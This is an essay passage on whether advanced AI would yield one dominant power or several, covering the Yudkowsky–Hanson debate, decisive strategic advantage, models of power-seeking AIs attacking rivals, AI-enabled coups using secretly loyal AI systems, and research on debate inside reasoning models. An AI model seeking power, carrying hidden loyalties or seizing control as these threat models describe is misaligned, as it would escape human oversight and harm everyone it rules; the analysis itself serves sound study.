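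Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, a database into which people typed millions of common-sense facts by hand. Hanson thought it a promising approach, but today's leading systems don't use it. Hanson also thought that computer copies of human brains would probably arrive before AI written by programmers, and they still seem far away. Yudkowsky argued that an AI good enough to do biology research could learn many other jobs, because the abilities behind such work are general. The wide range of tasks that a single language model can do fits his argument better than it fits the idea of an economy of narrow specialists.

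The evidence on whether AI needs accumulated human knowledge is mixed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games, which Yudkowsky took as evidence that a good design can do without centuries of expertise. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to do this. Language models are much more general, and they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. This supports Hanson's claim that a capable AI has to inherit a great deal from civilisation, though the models got it from text rather than from facts entered by hand.

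Yudkowsky and Hanson both underestimated how much computing power would matter, Yudkowsky more so. He suspected that a correctly designed mid-sized cluster could think at a high level, and even suggested that a desktop computer of 2008 might be enough for a mind of roughly human ability. Hanson wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI come when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods more vigorously, which describes the following decade well. But he did not foresee that a few companies would spend billions on computers, or that this spending would decide who could compete.

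This weakens the original local scenario, in which a cheap project in a basement takes over before anyone notices, because a company with several huge data centres is hard to overlook. It also weakens Hanson's picture, because a leaked idea is of little use to a firm that cannot afford to try it.

People who have scored the debate disagree about many items, largely because neither man wrote down precise forecasts. Hanson probably did better on the points most relevant to locality, but nobody has yet seen AI improve itself with little human help, which is the situation the two men were arguing about.

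### Services and groups of agents

Eric Drexler described a third possibility in a 2019 report on what he called comprehensive AI services. Each service does a limited job, such as translating a document, testing a program or designing a chip, and some services help develop others. AI can then speed up AI research without any single system rewriting itself, because the improvement happens across the whole collection of tools, data and engineers. The collection is general in the sense that it can produce a new service for almost any new task, but no individual service has to be an agent with long-term plans of its own.

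Drexler's model resembles UberTool's loop spread over an industry. One difficulty for the model is that a system handling a whole job can use what it learns in one part to do another part better, and customers often want to hand over a long job without dividing it up. Companies have therefore put a lot of effort into agents that work for hours on their own. The most popular models are also far more general than a translation or chip-design service.

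The model also leaves open who gets the gains. One company could own all the research services and use them only on its own products. Acceleration would then stay inside that company, even if it had built nothing resembling a single mind.

Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated the idea in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that pass work to one another, none of them fully general. For instance, one agent might plan a financial report while others collect the accounts, run the calculations and check the result. Using a specialist for each step can be cheaper than using the most powerful model for everything.

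A patchwork of agents could become very capable without any company having built or tested it as a whole. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want developers to test groups of agents as well as individual ones. They propose that agents trade in controlled markets, with audits, a reputation record for each agent, and limits on contact with the outside world.

They offer this as a possibility to prepare for, and its likelihood is hard to judge. Even if they are right, the patchwork may be less distributed than it looks. A thousand agents from a thousand firms could all run on models from the same three laboratories, and an improvement to one of those models would reach hundreds of firms at once, on terms the laboratory sets.

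### Leaks and leads today

In 2008 Hanson listed the conditions that let the best competitor pull far ahead of the rest, and Yudkowsky accepted every item and added several. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, when one success helps produce the next, and when competitors have very unequal resources. They shrink when information leaks, when competitors use common standards, and when they buy supplies from one another. The list is a good guide to today's industry because both sides of the debate endorsed it.

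So far leads have been short. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and another company took about a year to produce a model that was clearly as good. The lead has changed faster since then. Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI's models on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2025, about three months after GPT-5 came out, and OpenAI regained the lead with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If acceleration were strongly local, the same company should have stayed ahead and increased its lead.

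Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have also stayed fairly close to the best closed models. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that they trailed by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, it used its index to estimate an average lag of about three months. The two estimates use different methods, so comparing them doesn't prove that the gap narrowed. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, a three-month lag equals about 3.5 points.

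Information leaks in several ways. Researchers publish papers and change employers. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. A company can also learn a lot from seeing that something works. In September 2024, OpenAI showed its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, but did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model of the same kind and published its method. The leading companies also depend on many of the same suppliers, especially of chips, so none of them has come close to taking over its own supply chain.

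But some of these leaks may be closing. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the most expensive models rose about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024. If that continued, a $100 million training run would cost about $8 billion five years later. Hans Gundlach and colleagues also found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that better algorithms have helped large models much more than small ones. A stolen or published method is therefore most useful to the few companies that already have a lot of computing power.

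Public comparisons also miss whatever a company has not released. Suppose the leader uses a new model internally for six months before releasing it, and a rival finishes an equally good model three months after that release and publishes it immediately. The public lag is three months, but the rival was nine months behind. The rapid growth of AI coding inside OpenAI suggests that internal use is becoming more important. Rivals also cannot train on a model's answers until they have access to it.

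Automating research may also reduce how much knowledge a project loses when employees leave. Engineers who join a competitor take years of experience with them, but if AI does most of a laboratory's research, fewer people will understand the results well enough to carry them elsewhere. A thief could still copy the whole AI system, which would transfer far more than any departing employee could, provided the thief had the computers to run it.

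Yudkowsky's view would gain support if one company led for several years while its rivals fell further behind, both in months and in what their models could do. It would gain more if that company stopped selling access to its best models because using them for its own research had become more profitable. It would also gain more if rivals with as many chips still could not catch up, since that would mean the leader's advantage lay in discoveries that were not spreading.

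Hanson's view would gain support if AI took over most of the research at several laboratories and new methods still appeared at their rivals within months. The best test would be a period when progress clearly sped up. If the lag between companies shrank in proportion to the speedup, the second-place company would stay about as close in ability as before, and the acceleration would be shared even if it were very fast. A constant lag in months would be weaker evidence, because a three-month lag is a larger gap in ability when progress is faster.

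Companies could make this much easier to judge by reporting when they first used each model internally and how much of their progress came from their own AI systems. Faster progress across the whole industry would not be evidence for either side, since both men expected machine intelligence to accelerate it enormously.

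## Whether a lead can become lasting dominance

An AI project could keep all its discoveries to itself and still never rule anyone. A private lead turns into permanent control of the world only if four more things happen:

1. The lead in time becomes a large lead in capability.
2. The extra capability is enough to overcome every rival.
3. The leader uses it.
4. The resulting order lasts.

If each of the four steps had a 70% chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole chain would have about a 24% chance. Nobody knows the real figures, but a forecaster can think every step likely and the conclusion unlikely without contradiction.

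### What the two terms require

Bostrom (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to achieve complete world domination, so an actor could have one and never use it. The encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that it also depends on the period, because a technology that could have enabled someone to conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. Domination is also harder than destruction, so a government that could defeat its rivals only in a war that also killed its own people would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

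Bostrom defines a singleton as an existing arrangement that can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A state with a decisive advantage might leave its rivals alone and so never create a singleton. Countries could also form a singleton by treaty, even if none of them could have conquered the rest.

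Neither power implies rule by a few people. Elected representatives could make a singleton's decisions. Bostrom also imagines a superintelligent machine that guarantees basic security but that people barely notice in daily life. He would even count a universal, self-enforcing moral code as a singleton if it coordinated what the whole world did.

Far fewer people may build a technology than control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and building operators. They worked for the army, which answered to a government that American voters could remove. Those voters were about a tenth of the world's adults.

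### How a lead of months grows

Suppose two projects follow the same exponential curve, one of them some months behind. The leader's capability is then 2^(L/D) times the follower's, where L is the lead time and D is the doubling time.

| Lead | Doubling every year | Doubling every four months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

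A four-month lead makes the leader 1.26 times as capable as its nearest rival if capability doubles yearly, and 16 times as capable if it doubles monthly. In the second case, the leader might have 16 times as many AI researchers of the same quality.

If growth speeds up partway through a takeoff, the gap between the leader and its rivals can widen suddenly. In Bostrom's example of a year-long takeoff, an AI needs nine months to reach the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A rival six months behind reaches that point, where its fastest growth begins, in month 15, three months after the leader has become strongly superintelligent.

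The recent leads between AI companies are normal by historical standards, though near the short end of the range Bostrom found when he compared six Cold War technologies. The second superpower followed the first after between one month, for human spaceflight, and five years, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The gap for the atomic bomb was about four years. Bostrom concluded that two projects would almost never go through a takeoff at the same time if it took days or weeks, but that several probably would if it took decades.

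Copying usually helps followers catch up, but Bostrom thinks it might stop helping a project that falls far enough behind. Such a project may no longer understand the leader's methods, or may lack the equipment to use them.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his mistake

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that dominance does not require a sudden takeoff. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's picture of change like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. Even then, he put the chance that a single project would gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

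His evidence was military history. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world of thirty years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have had about a 90% chance of defeating everyone else combined. If progress runs ten times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage as a thirty-year lead did then, and if it runs a hundred times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough.

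Kokotajlo also argued that the leader would not have to out-invent the rest of the world. In his model, every project can use all the published ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas to work with, even if it makes only a small share of all discoveries. He expected leading companies to stop publishing and live on investors' money for several years. He thought leaks would not speed up along with research, because they would still come from the same sorts of people and institutions. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but a whole economy leaks far more than one company does.

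A few months later, Kokotajlo concluded that he had made a big mistake by confusing a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, so it is a year behind. If research everywhere speeds up tenfold, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year and needs only about five weeks to gain 100. The leader would need 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead. Acceleration reduces the lead needed for domination from thirty years to three, but it shrinks an existing lead by the same factor, so the leader is no closer to domination than before.

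The correction matters less if the leader's progress comes from its own work. If two projects rely only on their own work and follow the same curve, they stay the same number of months apart, as in the table, while the gap in capability keeps growing. So the argument depends on how much acceleration stays inside a project, which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about. Kokotajlo still thought that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a company a decisive advantage.

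The historical comparisons, which he did not withdraw, have another weakness. A modern fleet could have sunk every ship of thirty years earlier without being able to govern the countries that built them. Readers argued about a similar case in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's work. Cortés and Pizarro each brought down an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards, but they owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo replied there that an AI could use human allies in the same way. That seems right, but the outcome would then depend on politics as much as on technology.

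### Overcoming every rival

A modest technical advantage can be enough to win a war. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* series, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner describes the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. The coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and aircraft, but Iraqi officers could have understood all of this technology. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

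But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition did not try to govern it. When the United States did occupy Iraq in 2003, it spent years fighting an insurgency that had far worse equipment.

Nuclear deterrence is the biggest obstacle to this second step. Aschenbrenner also mentions an Iranian attack in which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99% of 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining three could have destroyed three cities. To dominate a nuclear power, a leader would need an almost perfect defence or a way to disable the other side's weapons before launch. It would also have to risk its own cities on a system untested in war. A superintelligence might solve these problems, for instance by finding a way to track every submarine, but someone would still have to build and deploy the equipment.

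Rivals may attack the leader before its advantage becomes decisive. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander imagines that Russia learns America will have nuclear weapons next year. Russia can surrender or make a desperate attempt to destroy the programme. A visible lead in AI would create the same incentive to attack, and large data centres are hard to hide. The leader could therefore be in the most danger in the months just before its lead becomes decisive.

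A company would also have to deal with its own government. In the reading-group discussion, Christiano calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become a thousand times more productive and still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a government was much more likely to confiscate such a company's assets than to lose its own to the company. The argument is weaker for bigger projects, since one that already spends $100 billion a year would need only a tenfold increase to reach the same size. Christiano also allowed that if AI research suddenly went from a small part of the economy to nearly everything that mattered, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

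Weaker countries could counter a leader by pooling their research or by refusing to trade with it. Kokotajlo thought that pooling research would be harder than organising an embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people working closely together. He added that a successful coalition would be another project, which might itself gain a decisive advantage. That is true by definition, but it concedes much of the argument, because world dominance by an alliance of thirty governments is a very different outcome from dominance by a single company.

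An embargo could hurt the leader because no AI company controls its own supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and most of those chips come from TSMC in Taiwan. But the leader would keep the chips it already had, so an embargo might take a year or more to have much effect. It could decide the outcome of a ten-year takeoff but would hardly matter in a three-month one.

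### Why the United States held back

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, but its lead probably wasn't a decisive strategic advantage in the first years. It had few bombs and no clear plan for using them, and one reader of *Superintelligence 7* points out that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing most of its manufacturing capacity to the German invasion. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does treat a four-year lead in nuclear weapons as a decisive strategic advantage.

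While only the United States had nuclear weapons, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both supported threatening or launching a first strike before the Soviet Union could build its own bomb. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put uranium mining and nuclear technology under an international agency and stopped any great power from vetoing penalties for breaking the rules. Stalin rejected the plan because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies. According to a comment on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, by 1953 the Soviet Union had enough warheads to retaliate, so the United States could no longer strike safely.

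Bostrom gives several reasons why a human organisation might not use a decisive advantage, and argues that they may not restrain an AI:

- States get less and less benefit from extra territory, so they rarely risk everything for more. An AI might value each additional resource as much as the last.
- Conspirators have to fear one another. If sixty people out of a hundred seize power, thirty-five of them might then push out the other twenty-five. An AI that is a single agent has no such problem.
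- Revolutions often turn out differently from what their leaders promised. A superintelligence might predict the results better.
- World conquest by nuclear war would have had an almost unthinkable cost. A much greater technological lead might allow the leader to disarm everyone without killing anyone.

The first two points assume a particular kind of AI. Developers might train a system to be cautious about irreversible actions, and a system made up of thousands of agents could have coordination problems of its own. The last point applies at least as strongly to people. If an American president in 1946 had been able to disarm the Soviet Union without bloodshed, the arguments for restraint would have been much weaker, so America's restraint is poor evidence of what a leader would do with that option.

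### The polarity problem

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call the question of whether one dominant AI or several will emerge the polarity problem. Their draft paper considers AIs that seek power and can plan strategically. In the simplest version, the first AI attacks the second, and it ends up alone if

attack time < lag time + defence time

Attack time is how long the first AI needs to prepare and carry out an attack once it is capable of one. The second AI becomes capable after the lag and then needs time to build its defence. Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 20 days and the lag is 15 days. The attack comes on day 30, but the defence would not be ready until day 35, so the defender loses even though defending is quicker than attacking.

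Lag can easily decide whether only one AI survives. In one example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, this is almost certain when the average lag is 60 units of time, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3. If the lag is 15 and an attack takes 30, the chance falls to about 0.3%. They suspect that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. If a computer system has a hundred flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has only a 1% chance of having fixed the one the attacker uses, but a defender with enough resources could find and fix nearly all of them.

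The length of the takeoff drops out of the formula because the model gives both AIs the same takeoff time. This conflicts with Bostrom's example, where the leader benefits from very fast growth at the end. They differ because in the model a completed defence stops every later attack, however capable the attacker becomes. That assumption is reasonable for a repaired software flaw, but much less so for a war in which one side keeps inventing new weapons.

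An AI also has to prefer attacking to leaving its rivals alone. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It should attack only if its chance of success is above 60%. If failure brought no serious punishment and was worth 55 instead, a chance of just over 11% would be enough. So threats of sanctions or retaliation could prevent an attack even if they did nothing to strengthen the defence.

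Having more rivals also makes attacking less attractive. If an AI has an independent 90% chance of beating each of ten rivals, it has only a 35% chance of beating them all. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AI has more reason to build a defence when it does not know whether it is ahead, so they suggest keeping AIs uncertain about one another's capabilities. The model assumes that the AIs cannot make binding deals, so better information cannot help them reach one, as it often does for opponents in ordinary diplomacy.

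They tentatively think several AIs would be safer for humans than one, provided the AIs did not fight persistent wars. But having more AI projects would make it harder to agree not to build such systems at all, so they hesitate to recommend it.

### Whether dominance would last

America's nuclear monopoly ended because the United States did not stop the Soviet programme. A leader that wants lasting dominance has to keep using its advantage to prevent anyone from catching up. Bostrom thinks a singleton might remain stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies became good enough to suppress every internal challenge.

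Bad governments today face outside pressure that a bad singleton would escape. Other countries may overtake or invade them, their people may emigrate, and successful societies elsewhere give reformers something to copy. An AI ruler also would not age, so it could avoid the succession struggles that have ended many dictatorships.

However, technology may help the opposition too. Bostrom mentions that cryptography could make strong central control harder. The ruler's own officials or AI systems might also develop different goals, and defeating foreign rivals would not prevent this.

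Dominance can matter without being permanent. A regime with a 10% chance of collapsing each century would have about even odds of surviving for 660 years. Because nobody has ever ruled the whole world, any such number is a guess, and the last step of the argument has the least evidence.

### People who seize power with AI

In reply to Kokotajlo, Christiano agreed that a major country might pull ahead technologically and win a war, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company would not have to fight its government if it could take control from within, for example through lobbying and activism. He mostly had in mind a company that AI systems had already taken over, but human leaders could try the same thing.

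In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) study how a small group, or even one person, could seize power with AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. They think leaders of advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try, and that it could happen even in established democracies.

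Their central point is that rulers need other people. As *AI-enabled coups* notes, even dictators rely on soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. Those people can refuse, and a plan that would disgust most of them is hard to carry out. If AI systems do the work instead, a ruler may no longer need their consent. Forethought describes three risk factors:

1. Institutions could make their AI workforce loyal to an individual leader, and no longer to the law or the institution.
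2. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so that they appear to serve everybody until the crucial moment.
3. A few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems, because one project is far ahead of the others or because a small group controls access within it.

In the interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson distinguishes three routes to seizing power. Plotters might turn the existing armed forces against the government. A private group might build its own armed forces. An elected leader might use AI to dismantle the courts and other checks on power step by step.

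A head of state who takes the last route needs a lead over the people who could stop him at home, but not over other countries. The result would be a dictatorship in one country, which is far short of a singleton. But if that country already led the world in AI, the coup would give a few people control of any decisive advantage the country had.

The danger also depends on how much work governments have handed over to AI. Human soldiers can disobey if an army still relies on them for most tasks, and replacing them would take years and be difficult to hide. Secret loyalties in AI systems are more worrying because an army could adopt AI for good reasons, with public approval, and discover the loyalties too late. But a coup rarely needs the whole army, and a few loyal units may be enough if everyone else is slow or afraid to act.

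Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies forbid these uses, enforce the rules, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also want governments to increase oversight of the leading projects and to buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers, so that one compromised system could not control all of them. Sharing powerful systems adds risk, because each additional user is another possible source of theft or misuse. Giving courts, legislators and outside auditors supervised access would avoid much of that risk and still make it harder for a small group to have sole access to advanced AI.

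## Whether intelligence grows as one mind or as a society

Arguments about dominance mostly treat a powerful AI as one mind, or as a workforce that follows one plan. In March 2026 three researchers at Google challenged that picture. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, consider the idea of a single machine mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

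1. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units, and not from better individual brains.
2. Developers build today's AI from the record of human exchange.
3. Reasoning models work through problems by a kind of internal debate.
4. So the next leap will also be plural and social, and it will include people.

They support the first premise with the example of language, which let knowledge accumulate across generations, and then with writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the whole economy, so in their view the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

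Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from "centaurs", mixed teams of people and AI agents. One person might direct many agents, or many people and agents might work together in changing combinations. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the problem and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could do the same. They imagine eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions of agents, and intelligence growing the way a city does.

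### The global brain and the library

The idea is older than language models. From the mid-1990s the Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen wrote about a "global brain" made up of all the people on Earth, their computers and the links between them. He and Johan Bollen built a small experimental web whose links grew stronger when readers used them, much as connections between neurons do. Such a web can come to link related ideas without any reader intending it.

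In a 2012 reply to Chalmers, Heylighen argued that intelligence depends on constant contact with the outside world, so superhuman intelligence could not develop inside a sealed machine. He expected it only in a network of people, computers and other technology, which Vinge had listed as one of four routes to the singularity. His objection holds for a sealed machine, but AI agents now search the internet, run programs and see the results.

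Farrell and colleagues, who compared AI models to print and markets, give the best defence of the second premise. A market price compresses a huge amount of information about who has what and who wants it, and buyers can use the price without knowing the details. Farrell and colleagues think a large model does something similar for written culture. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter draws on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers.

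But Farrell and colleagues also conclude that large models are not intelligent agents and that making them bigger will not change this. Evans and colleagues describe a future full of "socially intelligent minds", most of them non-biological. The two papers share an author, the sociologist James Evans, but they are hard to reconcile unless an agent is something more than the model it runs on. Farrell and colleagues allowed that other kinds of AI might one day become agents, but their description from early 2025 looks incomplete now that companies run language models as agents for hours at a time.

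The second premise is true, but it is about where AI's abilities came from. It doesn't show that further advances must come from many contributors, since a scientist who learned everything from other people's books can still make the next discovery alone.

### Debate inside a reasoning model

The third premise rests on one set of experiments, reported in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas also helped to write. The team gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other fields to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. They then had another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, count four conversational behaviours in the written reasoning: asking and answering questions, shifting to another perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciling them.

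The reasoning models did much more of this, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for text length and compared models on the same problems. The share of texts with repeated questions and answers was about 35 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model built on the same base, and 46 points higher for QwQ-32B than for its ordinary counterpart. Conflict between perspectives was also 29 points more common in QwQ-32B, but Kim and colleagues do not list it among the significant increases for DeepSeek-R1, which is a slight problem for a theory about debate.

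Gemini also judged how many distinct perspectives each text contained. The post *a closer look at the societies of thought paper* gives averages, read off a chart, of 2.9 for reasoning models and 1.4 for the others. Kim and colleagues checked the method on 1,196 transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers had a correlation of 0.86 with the true number, and Gemini assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. So it is fairly good at telling real speakers apart, but this check doesn't show whether a model's text contains anything like separate speakers.

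So far this is only a correlation. To test for a cause, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a much smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of separate features, and picked a feature that is active around expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Then they strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

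Strengthening the surprise feature raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1% to 54.8% and made all four conversational behaviours more common. Weakening it lowered accuracy only to 23.8%. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy about 4 percentage points more than strengthening other random features, so most of the 27.7-point gain was specific to surprise.

More frequent checking could also explain this result. The model checked its answers much more often when the feature was stronger, and in Countdown it helps to notice a wrong total and try again, which a single careful person also does. Kim and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits accounted for slightly less than a quarter of the effect and that the rest came directly from the feature, but this kind of statistical model can't rule out some other internal process that produces both the conversation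 and the better answers.

The training experiments are stronger evidence. Kim and colleagues took Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model that could solve almost no Countdown puzzles, and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. After 250 steps it solved about 58% of the puzzles, and questions and conflicts between perspectives had become more common, though neither was directly rewarded. Before this training, they also prepared some models with example dialogues between two to four characters, and others with monologues that solved the same puzzles.

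| Model and stage of training | Dialogue first | Monologue first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

*A closer look at the societies of thought paper* points out that the Qwen models ended up at almost the same accuracy, so for them dialogue mainly sped up learning. The Llama models' accuracies did not converge.

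The two sets of examples may differ in more than the number of voices. In the sample dialogue that Kim and colleagues print, the characters reach 20, see that they need 32 and start again, while the sample monologue goes straight to the answer. If these samples are typical, the models may have benefited from seeing mistakes and corrections, whether one voice or several made them. A good follow-up would add monologues that contain the same mistakes and corrections.

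Evans and colleagues claim much more than these results show when they write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for the models' accuracy advantage". Nobody changed the behaviour of DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B themselves, and the analysis of those models attributes only about 20% of their advantage to the social behaviours. Kim and colleagues are more careful in their own discussion, where they say that the social structure "might not be epiphenomenal" and leave open whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. A weaker version of the third premise seems right: models reason better when they question their first idea and try others, and training often leads them to do so in conversational language.

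### Intelligence in human groups

Evans and colleagues also draw on research about human teams. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single number for general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over scarce resources.

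Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor, which Woolley and colleagues called *c*, explained 43% of the variation in the first study and 44% in the second. In the first study, it predicted how well each group then played checkers against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52. Across both studies, *c* correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, and worse if a few people did most of the talking.

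Later research has made this much less certain. *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016) reports three studies with 312 people, in which individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) combines results from 857 groups and reports an average correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on other group tasks. That correlation explains about 7% of the variation, compared with 27% for the checkers result.

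*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defends the original finding with 22 studies of 1,356 groups. Woolley is a co-author, and all the data came from the team's own online set of tests. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) objects that most of the published studies that analysis left out had reached different conclusions. It also reports a new experiment in which two factors fitted the results better than one, but 29 groups are too few to settle much. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) identifies a problem with the measure of social skill. Many people score close to the maximum on the test, which uses photographs of eyes, so it distinguishes poorly between them.

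As one would expect, the better studies find that the way people work together makes some difference. But these experiments can't show that a society will outthink a far more capable single mind, because all the members were human and their abilities fell within a narrow range. A well-run group of three average chess players might beat a badly run group, but both would lose to a grandmaster.

### Whether the old pattern has to continue

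Evans and colleagues make the history in the first premise sound more one-sided than it is. Their first example is that primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar, whose work they cite, found that primate species living in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. Social life may have been the cause, but individual brains also got better. Hanson and Yudkowsky had a similar disagreement about humans. If social life and better brains usually came together, a list of past leaps cannot show which one caused them.

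Even if this history is right, the old pattern may have come from a limit that no longer applies. As Yudkowsky told Hanson, human brains stayed almost the same throughout, so the only way to get more thinking done was to connect more people. AI developers can use more chips, train a larger model or let it work for longer.

Evans and colleagues could defend their conclusion by replying that a bigger model will still be a society on the inside, but the conclusion would then mean almost nothing. If one machine that argues with itself counts as a society, the single mind that Yudkowsky feared would count too, and his scenario would not have to change.

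The analogy with evolution raises a similar problem. Evans and colleagues compare the coming change to major transitions such as the origin of bodies made of many cells. A body is a society of cells, but those cells gave up the ability to live and reproduce separately, and together they act as one.

It's also unclear why people would stay in the society. They took part in every earlier leap because nobody else was available. The word "centaur" comes from chess, where for some years a person with a computer could beat a computer alone, as Vinge had hoped. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner probably adds little or nothing. People may stay useful for longer in work that depends on trust or on knowing what other people want. That is a reason to expect mixed teams in some fields, but it has little to do with how intelligence grew in the past.

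### Many copies of one model

A lawyer preparing for trial may argue the other side's case aloud. This is useful, but it does not replace an opposing lawyer who has different evidence, wants a different result and can object. The voices in a model's reasoning share the same training and information. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, they also shared one reward, which depended only on the final answer and its format.

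Separate agents can check one another better, especially if they see different evidence. But copies of one model are likely to share many of its mistakes. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) compares debate with majority voting among copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the debates, the copies read one another's answers and could revise their own. In the majority vote, they answered separately and the most common answer was chosen. The figures are the percentages of correct answers.

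| Task | One copy | Majority vote | Debate, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 42.0 | 59.2 | 72.0 |
| School mathematics | 38.2 | 60.4 | 62.7 |
| Formal logic | 24.2 | 30.5 | 33.7 |
| Medicine | 55.6 | 58.6 | 57.6 |
| Common sense | 60.4 | 68.7 | 64.4 |
| Helpful and harmless replies | 26.0 | 37.2 | 33.2 |

Several copies of the model did better than one on every task. Debate beat a simple vote on three tasks and lost on the other three. Much of the benefit therefore came from having several attempts, not from the discussion. The method of debate also matters, since another version reached 50.9% on helpful and harmless replies but only 37.7% on arithmetic, worse than a single copy. Stronger models might debate better than this very small one.

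Shared mistakes limit how much extra copies can improve accuracy. Suppose each of five agents is right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. Now suppose each agent is still right 70% of the time overall, but they share a blind spot that makes them all wrong on a fifth of the questions. If their other mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 79% of the time, and no number of extra copies could raise that above 80%.

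The obvious remedy is to use different models. Farrell and colleagues suggest "society-like" systems in which models with different perspectives debate one another and help find gaps in human expertise. This would help as long as the models differ enough, which is uncertain because companies train them on such similar material.

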